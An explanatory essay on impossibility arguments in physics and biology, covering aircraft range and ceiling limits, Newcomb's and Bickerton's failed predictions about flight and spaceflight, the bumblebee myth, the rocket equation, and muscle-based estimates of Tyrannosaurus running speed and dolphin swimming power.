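The aircraft's size appears in the equation only through ratios. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Art of approximation* (2008) uses this fact to compare a Boeing 747-400 with a bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird that migrates from Alaska to New Zealand. It takes the energy content of the bird's fuel from the nutrition label on a pack of butter. By this kind of estimate, a plane and a well-fed migrating bird should have about the same maximum range, even though they have hardly any parts in common. The 747-400's maximum range was 13,450 km, and the longest nonstop flight then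 known for a godwit was 11,570 km.

The logarithm makes very long flights much harder. Each extra kilogram of fuel adds to the weight the engines have to push, so it adds less distance than the one before. The 777-200 would have to weigh about 800,000 times as much at take-off as at landing to fly 384,000 km, which is the distance to the Moon, or almost ten times around the Earth. The rocket equation contains a similar logarithm, which is why rockets are mostly fuel.

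Waitz also calculates the aircraft's range with other energy sources. Liquid hydrogen has 2.8 times as much energy per kilogram as kerosene, but it is so much less dense that the same tanks would hold less than a tenth of the mass, and the range would be about 6,100 km. If the fuel were replaced by the same weight of batteries, at 2.5 million joules per kilogram, the range would be only about 820 km, because batteries store less energy and, unlike kerosene, don't get lighter as they are used.

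### Safety margins

These calculations use rough figures, and some conclusions can tolerate much larger errors than others. The *safety margin* of a limit argument is the factor by which the requirement exceeds the bound. At 100 km and orbital speed, the wings would have to support the aircraft's whole weight but could support only about 0.2% of it, so the margin is about 500.

When a result comes from multiplying and dividing its inputs, the errors in the inputs multiply too. If the true air density, wing area and lift coefficient were each five times larger than the figures above, the lift would be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times larger, but the wings would still support only about a quarter of the weight. The lift coefficient is doubtful because nobody has measured it for an airliner at 7.8 km/s in air this thin. However, it would have to be hundreds of times larger than any value for an ordinary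 wing to change the conclusion.

For a claim about range, the margin depends on the distance in question:

| Claim about the 777-200 | Main facts used | Error that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Its wings can't hold it up at 100 km | Weight, wing area, lift coefficient, air density | A factor of about 500 |
| On batteries, it can't fly from London to New York (about 5,600 km) | Battery weight and energy, total weight, L/D, engine efficiency | A factor of about 7 |
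| With 330 passengers, it can't fly from Los Angeles to Sydney (about 12,000 km) | Take-off and landing weights, fuel energy, L/D, engine efficiency | About 10% |

The claim about Sydney follows from the estimate of 10,900 km, but it is probably false for the longer-range version, since Boeing's upper figure is 13,800 km. The claim about batteries relies on the same physics but is safe because it has a larger margin for error. A person who knows only that both claims rely on the Breguet equation can't tell which to trust.

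The estimate of 18,000 km for an empty aircraft isn't a firm upper limit either. In April 1997, the longer-range version of the 777-200 flew about 20,000 km nonstop from Seattle to Kuala Lumpur. That version can take off heavier than 275,000 kg, and a tailwind adds ground distance that the equation leaves out.

More careful methods reduce the error but don't remove it. Poll and Schumann compared their estimates of fuel use with recordings from 885 flights by six types of airliner. On average, their totals were within 3% for five of the types and 10% too low for the Airbus A320. Some of the difference may come from errors in the recorded take-off weights, because airlines estimate the weight of their passengers instead of weighing the loaded aircraft. Engines also get dirty and wear out, which can raise fuel consumption by about 5% before an airline does anything about it. An error of 5% amounts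 to 600 km over a 12,000 km flight, so it matters only for distances close to the aircraft's maximum range.

The lift equation is also enough to show that the 777-200 can't fly at 100 km, but its actual ceiling depends on several things. Poll and Schumann describe one limit from the wing, which begins to shake as it approaches a stall, and another from the engines, which run out of power to climb. The third is the strength of the cabin, which has to hold air at a much higher pressure than the air outside. For a typical airliner with a light load at standard temperature, the cabin sets the limit. With a heavy load, or in air 20 °C warmer, the engines do. The permitted maximum for the 777-200 is 43,100 feet (about 13.1 km), which nobody could work out from its weight and wing area.

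### Why the wiring doesn't matter

None of these calculations include the wiring, the software or the shape of the turbine blades. Some of these parts are left out because a number in the equation already includes their effect. For example, the shape and condition of the turbine blades affect the range only by changing the engine's efficiency, so once the efficiency is fixed, the range is the same whichever blades produced it. This is a case of conditional irrelevance, where further detail doesn't change the outcome once certain general facts are given.

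The wiring is different, because no number in the equations represents it. But to show that the airliner can't do something, we can assume that all the wiring works perfectly. A broken wire could stop the aircraft from reaching 12 km, but even perfect wiring wouldn't let it fly at 100 km. We can therefore establish a limit without knowing about such parts, though not knowing about them does weaken the conclusion that the aircraft can cross an ocean.

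### Changing the system

Getting around any of these limits means changing the system. The airliner would need to carry an *oxidiser*, which is oxygen or a chemical that does the same job, to run its engines without air. Its engines would then be rockets, and their thrust could push it upwards at 100 km, where the lift equation would still hold and its wings would still be useless.

The X-15, an American rocket plane of the 1960s, had wings and looked like an aeroplane, and it flew as high as 108 km. McDowell suspects that a writer who claimed aeroplanes could already fly above 50 km was thinking of craft like the X-15. But the X-15 used its wings only on the way down through the lower atmosphere, where it flew as a glider. Higher up it steered with rocket thrusters, and McDowell counts it there as a spacecraft. The X-15 is a counterexample to the membership premise, that everything with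 wings belongs to the class of craft that depend on air, but it doesn't refute the bound premise, that such craft cannot fly above a certain height.

A range calculated for a single load of fuel no longer applies if an aircraft can refuel in flight. In 1949 the American bomber *Lucky Lady II* flew around the world without landing by refuelling from other aircraft. The Breguet equation holds for each stretch between refuellings, so an airliner that could fill up once in the air would fly about twice as far. Whether this counts as one aircraft flying further or as a larger system of aircraft and tankers is partly a matter of definition.

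An aircraft can also drop parts it no longer needs, as fighters do with empty fuel tanks and rockets do with their lower stages. Suppose the 777-200 could shed 40,000 kg of its structure after burning half its fuel. Applying the equation separately to the flight before and after the drop, then adding the results, gives about 21,500 km instead of 18,000 km. The lower figure doesn't apply here because it assumes that the aircraft loses weight only by burning fuel.

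The 18,000 km range limit is specific to the 777-200 as built, and another aircraft may fly farther without refuelling in flight or carrying an oxidiser. In 1986 the *Voyager*, a light propeller aircraft whose take-off weight was mostly fuel, flew around the world on a single load. The limits on lift and oxygen apply to every craft that depends on air for both, and no redesign that keeps this dependence can remove them.

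### Where the details decide

Many questions about an aircraft can't be answered from its weight, wing area and efficiency alone. For example, two light aircraft that match on all three can differ in whether they recover from a *spin*. A spin can begin when one wing stalls more deeply than the other, making the aircraft turn as it falls in a tight spiral. The pilot tries to stop the turning with the rudder, the movable surface on the tail fin. Whether this works depends on how the weight is distributed between the fuselage and the wings, where the aircraft balances, and whether the tailplane blocks the flow of air to the rudder.

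Whether a spin continues can depend on a small difference between the forces that sustain it and those that oppose it. A small error in estimating those forces can therefore lead to the wrong prediction, and more accurate values of the weight and wing area wouldn't help. So engineers drop scale models into vertical wind tunnels, and test pilots put real aircraft into spins.

Control software is even harder to judge from outside, because one wrong instruction can matter more than any quantity in the lift or range equations. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software that relied on that sensor alone repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing later changed the software to compare readings from two sensors. The change did not affect wing area or engine efficiency, so the lift and range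 calculations are the same for both versions.

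## Why have expert arguments that something could not fly failed?

Physics correctly rules out an airliner reaching space, but experts have used physics just as confidently to rule out flights that later took place. In 1901 and 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no machine made from known materials could carry people far through the air. In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton argued that no explosive had enough energy to send anything away from the Earth. A third calculation, now part of folklore, implied that bumblebees can't fly. All three arguments fit the three-premise form and their arithmetic is correct, but each has a false premise.

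### Newcomb's law of size

Newcomb's *Is the Airship Coming?* (*McClure's Magazine*, September 1901) compares two flying machines that are identical except that one is twice as large in every dimension. The larger machine weighs 2³ = 8 times as much but has only 2² = 4 times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to support twice the weight. Newcomb concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

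He returned to the subject in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903, a date given in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024). That was eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flights. In the version he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906), the small machine fits in a watch case and can carry a button. He claimed to have as complete a demonstration as any physical fact allows that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. His argument was roughly this:

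1. **Membership premise:** a machine that carries a person would consist of known materials and a known kind of engine.
2. **Bound premise:** no such machine can lift more than a tiny load besides itself.
3. **Requirement premise:** carrying a person means lifting about 150 pounds (68 kg) besides the machine.

The button example shows how the bound is supposed to arise. Suppose the small machine weighs a quarter as much as a button, so its wings support 1.25 buttons, including its own weight. If every dimension becomes s times larger, the wings support 1.25s² and the machine weighs 0.25s³, which leaves 1.25s² − 0.25s³ for the load. At s = 2 the load is three buttons, in line with Newcomb's guess of two or three. The load peaks at about 4.6 buttons when s is about 3.3, and at s = 5 the machine can lift only itself.

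This calculation assumes that both machines fly at the same speed. But lift grows with the square of speed, so the double-sized machine can support eight times the weight by flying about 1.4 (√2) times as fast. Newcomb knew that speed could make up for a small wing. He wrote in the same essay that a plane ten feet square would need a speed of no more than a few hundred feet per second to hold up a man.

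The extra speed takes extra power. If the ratio of lift to drag stays the same, a machine eight times as heavy, flying 1.4 times as fast, needs about 11 times the power. Newcomb estimated that an engine of twice the size would produce between four and eight times as much. Size therefore makes flight harder, but whether it makes flight impossible depends on how much power an engine produces for its weight and how light a strong wing can be. Newcomb gave no figures for actual engines. He asked whether a machine of any size could support a human being, and answered only that "we may well hesitate" to say yes.

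He did give a figure for materials in 1901, when he wrote that there might be hope if a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick could be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Such a sheet has a volume of 0.4 m³, so the metal's density could be at most 2,500 kg/m³, slightly below that of aluminium. No metal that light is as stiff as a board at that thickness, but a wing doesn't have to be a flat sheet.

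Alexander Graham Bell had already suggested getting around the law of size by combining many small machines instead of enlarging one. Newcomb accepted this, and said that his law applied only to machines "on the same model throughout". If the class K contains only enlarged copies of one model, the bound may well be true, but it doesn't cover a machine of a new design. Newcomb's conclusion was about every possible combination, so he needed K to contain everything that anyone could build from known materials. That class includes new designs, on which the law of size sets no bound, and the bound premise for it is false.

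### What the Wright brothers changed

The Wright Flyer of December 1903 weighed about 340 kg with its pilot and had about 47 m² of wing, five times the area of Newcomb's ten-foot square. Its airspeed was about 14 m/s, or 46 feet per second. By the lift equation, its wings needed a lift coefficient of about 0.6, close to that of a cruising airliner.

The Wrights made their wings of cloth over a wooden frame and stiffened them through the arrangement of the parts. Struts and wires joined an upper wing to a lower one about 1.8 m below it, forming a truss like the sides of a bridge. The brothers took this idea from the engineer Octave Chanute. *Chanute Experiments* describes how he started with weighted paper models, moved on to larger gliders with muslin wings that carried bricks in place of passengers, and then, encouraged by Otto Lilienthal's flights in Germany, progressed to full-sized machines.

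The Flyer's engine burned petrol, weighed roughly 80 kg and produced about 12 horsepower. If the plane's drag was about an eighth of its weight, it needed about 8 horsepower to stay in level flight (340 kg × 9.81 m/s² ÷ 8 × 14 m/s ≈ 5,800 watts). The propellers turned about three quarters of the engine's power into useful work, or 9 horsepower, which left little to spare. In his 1903 essay, Newcomb considered only steam and electricity, although Alberto Santos-Dumont had won a prize in Paris with a petrol-powered airship in 1901, according to Today in Science History.

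An aeroplane needed a way to stay balanced as well as a good engine. Samuel Langley's aeroplane, whose failed trial prompted Newcomb's second article, had an engine of about 50 horsepower and still fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights also let the pilot keep the machine balanced by twisting the wings and turning a rudder, and they learned to use these controls on gliders. Newcomb had counted the pilot as dead weight and thought a bird had an advantage because its brain was part of the machine.

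Newcomb also objected that an aeroplane stays up only because of its speed and so can't stop without falling. He saw that the pilot could tilt the wings up more steeply as the machine slowed, but complained that this would increase the resistance. More resistance helps a pilot who wants to land, and the steeper angle keeps up the lift until the machine is slow enough to touch down. Lilienthal had landed his gliders this way many times in the 1890s.

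The longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered only 260 metres, too short to refute Newcomb's claim about long distances, but later aircraft did refute it. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's claim alongside news of the flight.

### The bumblebee calculation

The best-documented source of the bumblebee story is a sentence about insects in general in *Le Vol des insectes* (1934), by the French zoologist Antoine Magnan. As translated in IFLScience's *The strange myth that bees shouldn't be able to fly*, Magnan wrote that he had applied the laws of air resistance to insects and had concluded, with the mathematician André Sainte-Laguë, "that their flight is impossible". According to the Swiss university EPFL, the sentence comes from the book's introduction. EPFL also says that Magnan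 was a professor of animal mechanics applied to aviation, so he obviously knew that insects fly.

The rest of the story is harder to confirm. Naturenet's *‘Some scientist’ once proved that bees can’t fly…?* (2008) reports that the story was going around German technical universities in the early 1930s, so it may be older than Magnan's book. Today I Found Out's *Bumblebee Flight Does Not Violate the Laws of Physics* (2013) mentions other versions that credit the physicist Ludwig Prandtl, the Swiss gas dynamicist Jacob Ackeret, or a drunken scientist with a napkin. The story also changed as people retold it. A popular 1968 book, which Today in Science History quotes, claims that Magnan made "very careful studies of bumblebee flight" and decided that bumblebees cannot fly at all.

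Naturenet says that the calculation compared a bee to an aeroplane of similar size and treated its wings as smooth, flat plates. In the three-premise form, it becomes:

1. **Membership premise:** a flying bumblebee is a small aircraft with fixed wings.
2. **Bound premise:** at a bumblebee's flying speed, fixed wings of that size can't support its weight.
3. **Requirement premise:** to stay in the air, the bumblebee's wings must support its weight.

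The lift equation makes the bound premise plausible. A worker bumblebee weighs about 0.18 g and has about 106 mm² of wing. Flying at 3 m/s with fixed wings, it would need a lift coefficient of about 3, more than twice the value at which a typical airliner's wing stalls. If it hovered, fixed wings would produce no lift because its speed would be zero.

But a bee's wings move even when its body doesn't. They beat about 155 times a second, and each stroke sweeps an arc of about 116°. The tips of its 13 mm wings average about 8 m/s. The parts nearer the body move more slowly, so a suitable average for calculating lift is about 4.6 m/s. At that speed, the bee can hover with a lift coefficient of 1 to 1.3, depending on how the wings' speed varies during the stroke. That is still close to or above the maximum for such a small, thin wing in a steady flow of air.

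Much of the remaining lift comes from the *leading-edge vortex*. An insect sweeps its wings at such a steep angle that the air separates from the wing at the front edge and rolls up into a spinning tube along the top. The low pressure inside the tube increases the lift. On an aeroplane's wing at such an angle, the vortex soon breaks away and the wing stalls. An insect's wing swings around a hinge, and this rotation helps keep the vortex in place. The stroke is also short, with a bumblebee's wing travelling only about four times its own width before it reverses and forms a new vortex.

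In 1996 Charles Ellington and his colleagues at Cambridge observed this vortex around hawkmoths and a large mechanical model of one. Michael Dickinson, Douglas Altshuler and their colleagues later used high-speed photography and robotic models to study bees, as Discover's *Another suburban legend shattered* reports.

The membership premise was therefore the false one, and the calculation showed that the theory of fixed wings doesn't cover insects. Everyone already knew that insects can fly, so nobody had to wait for a flight to discover the mistake.

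### Bickerton's gram of explosive

Bickerton was the first professor of chemistry at Canterbury College in New Zealand, according to Te Ara's *Bickerton, Alexander William* (2009), and was in his eighties when he dismissed the idea of shooting something at the Moon. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quotes his calculation in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). To escape the Earth's gravity, a projectile needs a speed of 7 miles (about 11,265 metres) per second. Each gram moving at this speed has 15,180 calories of energy, but a gram of nitroglycerin, which Bickerton took to be the most violent explosive, releases less than 1,500. He concluded that the explosive couldn't escape even if it had nothing to carry.

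1. **Membership premise:** a craft bound for the Moon would run on a chemical explosive.
2. **Bound premise:** no chemical explosive releases more than 1,500 calories per gram.
3. **Requirement premise:** to send anything away from the Earth, the explosive must release at least 15,180 calories per gram.

Bickerton's figure for the energy needed to escape Earth is correct. At 11,265 metres per second, each kilogram has about 63.5 million joules of kinetic energy, or 15,180 calories per gram. His bound on the energy a propellant can provide was a little too low, because, as Clarke points out, kerosene and liquid oxygen contain more energy per kilogram than nitroglycerin. A kilogram of kerosene releases 42.8 million joules and needs 3.4 kg of oxygen, so the mixture provides about 2,300 calories per gram. That is still less than a sixth of Bickerton's requirement, so correcting the bound doesn't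 show that a rocket could reach the Moon.

The serious mistake is in the requirement premise. Only the payload has to escape, and a rocket can burn most of its fuel fairly close to the Earth, so the energy from many grams of fuel can go into a single gram of payload. The same is true of a cannon, whose charge stays behind when the shell leaves. Nine years later, the columnist Kickshaws made the same mistake with almost the same numbers in *Random Notes*, a New Zealand newspaper column.

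### The rocket equation

The Russian schoolteacher Tsiolkovskiy (1903), in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines*, had already worked out how much fuel a rocket needs. He also had a better objection to cannons. The acceleration needed to send a projectile just 300 km up from a 300 m barrel would make everything inside it effectively weigh 1,001 times as much as normal. A rocket can avoid this by building up speed gradually.

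His equation follows from the conservation of momentum. Suppose that a rocket of mass m, far from any air or gravity, throws a small mass of gas dm backwards at a speed v_e relative to itself. The forward momentum that the rocket gains equals the backward momentum of the gas, so

m × dv = v_e × dm.

Each small gain in speed is therefore v_e × dm/m. Adding up these gains while the mass falls from m₀ to m₁ gives

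Δv = v_e ln(m₀/m₁),

where Δv ("delta-v") is the total gain in speed. Tsiolkovskiy noted that the final speed has no upper limit, although each extra kilogram of fuel adds less than the one before.

We can test Bickerton's conclusion with his own explosive. If all 1,500 calories per gram went into the motion of the exhaust, v_e would be about 3,540 m/s. To reach 11,265 m/s, the ratio m₀/m₁ would have to be e^(11,265/3,540), or about 24. So 23 kg of explosive could send 1 kg away from the Earth. The payload would get about 44% of the energy released, and the exhaust would get the rest.

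Real engines are less efficient. Kerosene and liquid oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 3,000 m/s, which raises the ratio to about 43. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen, which Tsiolkovskiy proposed, give about 4,400 m/s and a ratio of 13. The rocket must also carry tanks and engines, so designers divide it into stages and drop each one when it is empty. If each of three kerosene stages burns 75% of the mass it starts with and then drops another 8% as empty structure, the gains in speed add up to 3 × 3,000 × ln 4 ≈ 12,500 m/s, which leaves a little for gravity and air resistance during the climb. The payload is then 0.17³, or about 1/200, of the mass at launch.

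In 1959 the Soviet Luna 2 hit the Moon. Clarke puts its payload at half a ton and its fuel and oxygen at several hundred tons.

The same equation can also mislead. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a return trip to the Moon would need a take-off weight of a million tons for each pound of payload. Clarke put the figure at roughly one ton with the rockets of about 1960. He blamed Campbell's assumptions, which included a wasteful route and such slow acceleration that the rocket used most of its fuel to overcome gravity. Because the mass ratio depends exponentially on Δv, an error in the assumptions could produce a much larger error in the result. With the same exhaust speed and no allowance for structure, overestimating Δv by a factor of less than three is enough to make the answer a million times too large. When a requirement comes from an exponential, a huge gap between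 it and the bound is therefore weak evidence of a safe margin.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Clarke divided mistaken claims of impossibility into two kinds. In a *failure of nerve*, the experts have all the relevant facts but don't accept the conclusion that follows from them. In a *failure of imagination*, they reason correctly from the facts available, but a vital fact is still undiscovered and they don't admit that it might exist.

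Clarke's main example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never know what the stars are made of. Later that century, astronomers began to find out by splitting starlight with a spectroscope. Another of his examples is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who made fun of the idea of harnessing atomic energy. Rutherford died in 1937, shortly before scientists discovered that splitting uranium atoms releases far more energy than it requires.

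The three arguments about flight don't fit these categories neatly. Clarke classed Newcomb's as a failure of nerve because the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. But he also wrote that Newcomb didn't understand aerodynamics, which suggests ignorance of the facts rather than a refusal to face them. Newcomb also allowed for new discoveries, saying that people might fly if someone found a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way to reverse gravity. He failed to foresee a better design made from materials he already knew. Some of the knowledge behind that design, such as the Wrights' wind tunnel measurements of wing shapes, was largely unpublished when he wrote.

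Bickerton could have found the necessary facts. Tsiolkovskiy's work was little known outside Russia, but Goddard (1921), the American rocket pioneer, had publicly answered critics of the Moon rocket five years earlier. But Bickerton's mistake was about which mass has to escape, so more courage would not have corrected it. Magnan fits neither category, since he never predicted that insects would fail to fly.

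Clarke's categories do separate errors that a careful reader could have caught from errors that nobody could have. Anyone who asked where the burnt fuel goes could have corrected Bickerton in 1926, but the spectroscopic evidence that refuted Comte was not available in 1835. A reader could still have noticed that Comte's "never" covered methods of observation not yet invented, and that he had no law ruling them all out.

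### How often are such claims right?

Clarke drew what he called Clarke's Law from his examples. It concerns a distinguished but elderly scientist: "When he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." But the examples don't show how often experts are wrong, because Clarke collected only their mistakes and didn't count the claims that held up. Twenty famous mistakes might come from 25 claims of impossibility, which would make the experts wrong 80% of the time, or from 2,000, which would make them wrong 1% of the time. Clarke also wrote with hindsight about spaceflight, since according to the Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke*, he began the essays behind the book in 1958, the year after the first satellite.

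Correct claims of impossibility, such as the claim that a perpetual-motion machine can't work, attract little attention. Clarke himself treated such machines as a wild dream. His examples show that eminence and correct arithmetic don't guarantee a true conclusion, but they don't show how often experts are wrong.

Optimistic forecasts can fail too. In a talk given around 1970, Clarke said that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001. He also said that within a few decades people could, if they tried, develop a much more intelligent animal, perhaps based on the chimpanzee, to work as a household servant. Newcomb was wrong about aeroplanes, but he was right to warn against reasoning that nothing is impossible because people have achieved many wonders.

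Newcomb also correctly called some things impossible in the same articles. He reported that mathematicians had proved that three ancient problems, including squaring the circle, have no solution. He also rejected a proposal to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin, hollow container, because no known substance would withstand the outside air pressure.

A short calculation supports him for a plain spherical shell. A shell of radius R and thickness t can float only if it weighs no more than the air it displaces, so t/R can be at most ρ_air/(3ρ_shell), which is about 1/6,750 for aluminium. Even a perfect thin sphere buckles at a pressure of about 1.2E(t/R)², where E is the stiffness of the material, about 70 billion pascals for aluminium. An aluminium shell thin enough to float would therefore buckle at about 1,900 pascals or less, under 2% of normal air pressure. The buckling pressure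 depends on the ratio t/R and not on size alone, so a larger or smaller balloon would also buckle.

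## What can biologists infer from an animal's anatomy?

Magnan's conclusion about insects did little harm, because anyone can watch an insect fly. Palaeontologists can't observe the extinct animals they study, so they use bones, teeth and sometimes footprints to try to work out what an animal ate, how it moved and how fast it could run. Biologists have reasoned this way about living animals too, for example inferring a dolphin's top speed from its muscles, or a bird's intelligence from the layout of its brain.

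### Cuvier's correlation of parts

In the early nineteenth century, the French naturalist Georges Cuvier claimed that anatomists could infer the rest of an animal from a few bones. He reasoned that an animal that can digest only flesh needs teeth that cut it, claws that hold prey, legs that can catch it and senses that detect it from a distance. If one of these parts were missing, the others would be useless, so only certain combinations can exist. Cuvier called this principle the *correlation of parts* and compared it to the way a curve's equation determines all its properties.

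Cuvier's most famous demonstration used a small skeleton in a block of gypsum from Montmartre in Paris. Its jaw and teeth looked like an opossum's. Living opossums have two extra bones that project forward from the pelvis, so he predicted that the fossil would have them too. He then scraped away the stone in front of witnesses and uncovered both bones.

Cuvier's prediction was correct, but it relied little on function. An opossum's teeth don't require extra bones in the pelvis, and he knew only that the two go together in living animals. He admitted that some correlations have to be learned from observation. He gave the example that animals that chew the cud have cloven hooves, which he doubted anyone could have guessed without seeing it.

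Observed correlations can have exceptions. Chalicotheres, extinct relatives of horses and rhinoceroses, had teeth like those of hoofed plant-eaters but large claws on their feet. Cuvier attributed one of these claws to a giant pangolin, and for decades palaeontologists assigned the teeth and the claws to different animals. Claws can hold prey, but they can also dig or pull down branches, so biologists can't infer an animal's diet from its claws alone.

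Palaeontologists now use living relatives to decide which correlations to trust. In 1995 Lawrence Witmer set out a rule for this, the *extant phylogenetic bracket*. The closest living relatives of the extinct dinosaurs are birds and crocodilians. If both groups have a muscle that leaves a particular scar on the bone, and a dinosaur's bone has the same scar, the dinosaur very probably had the muscle, because all three inherited it from a common ancestor. If only one of the two living groups has the muscle, the inference is weaker. If neither has it, palaeontologists need other evidence.

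Biologists can also measure how well a feature predicts an ability. *Maniraptoran pelvic musculature highlights evolutionary patterns in theropod locomotion* (2021) uses the share of the pelvis's muscle attachments that belongs to the main hip-extending muscles. A large share suggests a good runner. In the predatory dinosaur *Allosaurus* the share is 48%, which on its own would indicate a very good runner. But its lower legs were only moderately long and its feet lacked the specialised structure of the best runners, so it was probably a moderate runner.

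### Could Tyrannosaurus run fast?

*Tyrannosaurus* weighed about six tonnes and walked on two legs. According to Physics Today's *How Fast Could Tyrannosaurus rex Run?* (2002), Gregory Paul and Robert Bakker noticed that its skeleton resembled those of birds and other fast runners, and suggested by analogy that it could reach at least 20 m/s (45 mph). Others reasoned from physics and arrived at lower speeds. James Farlow and his colleagues, for instance, calculated that a fall at high speed would have killed the animal, and concluded that it probably moved no faster than 10 m/s.

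Footprints could settle whether *Tyrannosaurus* was able to run, since the ratio of stride length to leg length gives an estimate of speed. Tracks show that smaller two-legged dinosaurs ran. Nobody has found running tracks from a very large one, but that is only weak evidence that they couldn't run, because animals walk much more than they run and few fossil beds are big enough to record several strides of a running *Tyrannosaurus*.

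Hutchinson and Garcia (2002), in *Tyrannosaurus was not a fast runner*, asked how much leg muscle the animal would have needed to run fast. They considered the middle of a running stride, when one leg supports the whole body. In a fast run on two legs, the ground pushes up on that leg with a force of about 2.5 times the animal's weight. This force tends to fold the leg at the hip, knee, ankle and toes, and the *extensor muscles*, which straighten the joints, must resist it.

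The muscle needed at each joint follows from a short chain of steps. A muscle pulls at some distance r from the centre of the joint, so to resist a turning effect M it needs a force of M/r. The maximum force per unit of cross-section, σ, is about 300,000 newtons per square metre in vertebrates generally, so the cross-section has to be at least M/(rσ). Multiplying by the length of the muscle fibres, L, gives the volume, and multiplying by the density of muscle, d, gives the mass:

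muscle mass = M × L × d / (r × σ)

At each hip of *Tyrannosaurus*, the turning moment M was about 75,000 newton-metres, the muscles' moment arm r was 0.37 m and their fibre length L was 1.2 m. Muscle has a density of 1,060 kg/m³, so each hip needed about 860 kg of extensor muscle. With a small correction for the angle of the fibres, this is 15% of the animal's weight. The knee needed 3.6%, the ankle 15% and the toes 9%, which makes 43% for one leg and 86% for both.

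Hutchinson and Garcia converted this to a speed using the *Froude number*, v²/(gh), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is hip height. Animals with the same Froude number tend to move in similar ways. An ostrich running at 12 m/s has a Froude number of 16 and pushes on the ground with a force of 2.7 times its weight. An animal with a hip height of 2.5 m would have the same Froude number at √(16 × 9.81 × 2.5), or about 20 m/s.

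They tested the model on two living animals that they could dissect:

| Animal | Extensor muscle needed per leg for fast running | Extensor muscle present per leg |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 4.7% of body mass | 8.8% |
| Alligator, on its hind legs | 7.7% | 3.6% |
| *Tyrannosaurus*, best estimate | 43% | 7–10% (estimated) |
| *Tyrannosaurus*, most favourable assumptions | 13% | 7–10% (estimated) |

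The model gave the right answer for both living animals, since chickens run well and alligators can't run on two legs. But the chicken weighed 2.9 kg and the alligator 5.9 kg, and the model then had to work for an animal at least a thousand times heavier. Physics Today reported that many critics wanted it tested on larger living animals, and that Hutchinson had begun work on ostriches and rhinoceroses.

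Size matters because scaling up an animal increases its weight faster than the cross-section of its muscles, just as Newcomb argued that scaling up a flying machine increases its weight faster than its wing area. Hutchinson and Garcia calculated that a chicken enlarged to 6,000 kg would need 99% of its mass as extensor muscle in each leg. A *Tyrannosaurus* skeleton is a finished design, unlike Newcomb's flying machines, so there are far fewer ways around this limit.

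In the three-premise form, the argument against a speed of 20 m/s is:

1. **Membership premise:** *Tyrannosaurus* was a two-legged vertebrate with ordinary vertebrate muscle.
2. **Bound premise:** no such animal has more than 25% of its mass as extensor muscle in each leg.
3. **Requirement premise:** to run at 20 m/s, *Tyrannosaurus* needed 43% in each leg.

The bound is generous, because in living four-limbed vertebrates all the muscles together usually make up half of the body or less. The requirement is less certain because it depends heavily on posture, which bones don't fully determine. A person can stand upright for much longer than in a half squat, because straight legs bring the joints closer to the line of the force from the ground. When Hutchinson and Garcia straightened the legs of their *Tyrannosaurus* model, the requirement dropped from 43% to 17%, and shorter muscle fibres reduced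 it to 13%. Fibres proportioned like a chicken's raised it to 50%.

The requirement of 13% is below the bound of 25%, so the argument has to rely on the estimate that the animal actually had 7–10%. The requirement is 1.3 to 1.9 times that estimate, which is the argument's safety margin. Hutchinson told Physics Today that a speed of 11 m/s "would be pushing it" and that 20 m/s was unreasonable. He and Garcia declined to name an exact maximum.

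### Later work on Tyrannosaurus

Later researchers focused on how much muscle the animal had. *Estimating Mass Properties of Dinosaurs Using Laser Imaging and 3D Computer Modelling* (2009) reports that the ratio of hind-limb muscle to total mass affects predicted top speed more than anything else. Its best estimate for the skeleton whose leg bones Hutchinson and Garcia had digitised is that a whole hind leg made up 16% of the body's mass, far less than the 43% that the extensor muscles alone would have needed.

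Hutchinson himself then revised the muscle estimate upwards with a new group of colleagues. *A Computational Analysis of Limb and Body Dimensions in Tyrannosaurus rex* (2011) suggested that, in proportion to the body, the leg extensors may have been as large as those of any living animal, including ostriches and their relatives, and perhaps twice as large as those of elephants and rhinoceroses. The group called these estimates crude and said that several assumptions biased them towards too much muscle. Even so, the change weakens the case against moderate running, where the margin was already small.

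Bone strength sets another limit. *Investigating the running abilities of Tyrannosaurus rex using stress-constrained multibody dynamic analysis* (2017) describes a computer simulation that rejected any gait that put too much stress on the skeleton. True running would probably have overloaded the leg bones, so the simulated animal could only walk. Long leg bones made the problem worse in the simulation, although Paul and Bakker had treated the animal's long legs as a sign of speed. This argument depends less on muscle size than the earlier one, so it supports that argument just as the lack of oxygen at 100 km supports the argument about an airliner's wings. The paper's introduction still describes the top speed as unsettled. Running at 20 m/s looks very unlikely, but a slow run remains open to dispute.

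### Gray's paradox

Muscles are missing from fossils, so errors about them are to be expected, but biologists have also misjudged the muscles of a living animal. In *Studies in Animal Locomotion VI. The Propulsive Powers of the Dolphin* (1936), the British zoologist Gray used a report of a dolphin that overtook a ship in the Indian Ocean. According to The Scientist's *Fluke Forces*, the ship was 41 m long and moving at 8.5 knots, and the dolphin passed it from stern to bow in 7 seconds. The dolphin was therefore swimming at about 20 knots, or 10 m/s.

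Gray treated the dolphin as a rigid body and calculated the drag on it. At a steady speed v, the power needed to overcome drag is

P = ½ρv³SC_D,

where ρ is the density of the water, S is the area of the dolphin's skin and C_D is the drag coefficient. The drag coefficient depends on the *boundary layer*, the thin layer of water next to the skin. Drag from friction is low if this layer is *laminar*, which means that it slides past in smooth sheets, and much higher if it is turbulent. At a dolphin's size and speed, one would expect turbulence. Gray concluded that the muscles would then have to be at least seven times as powerful as those of other mammals.

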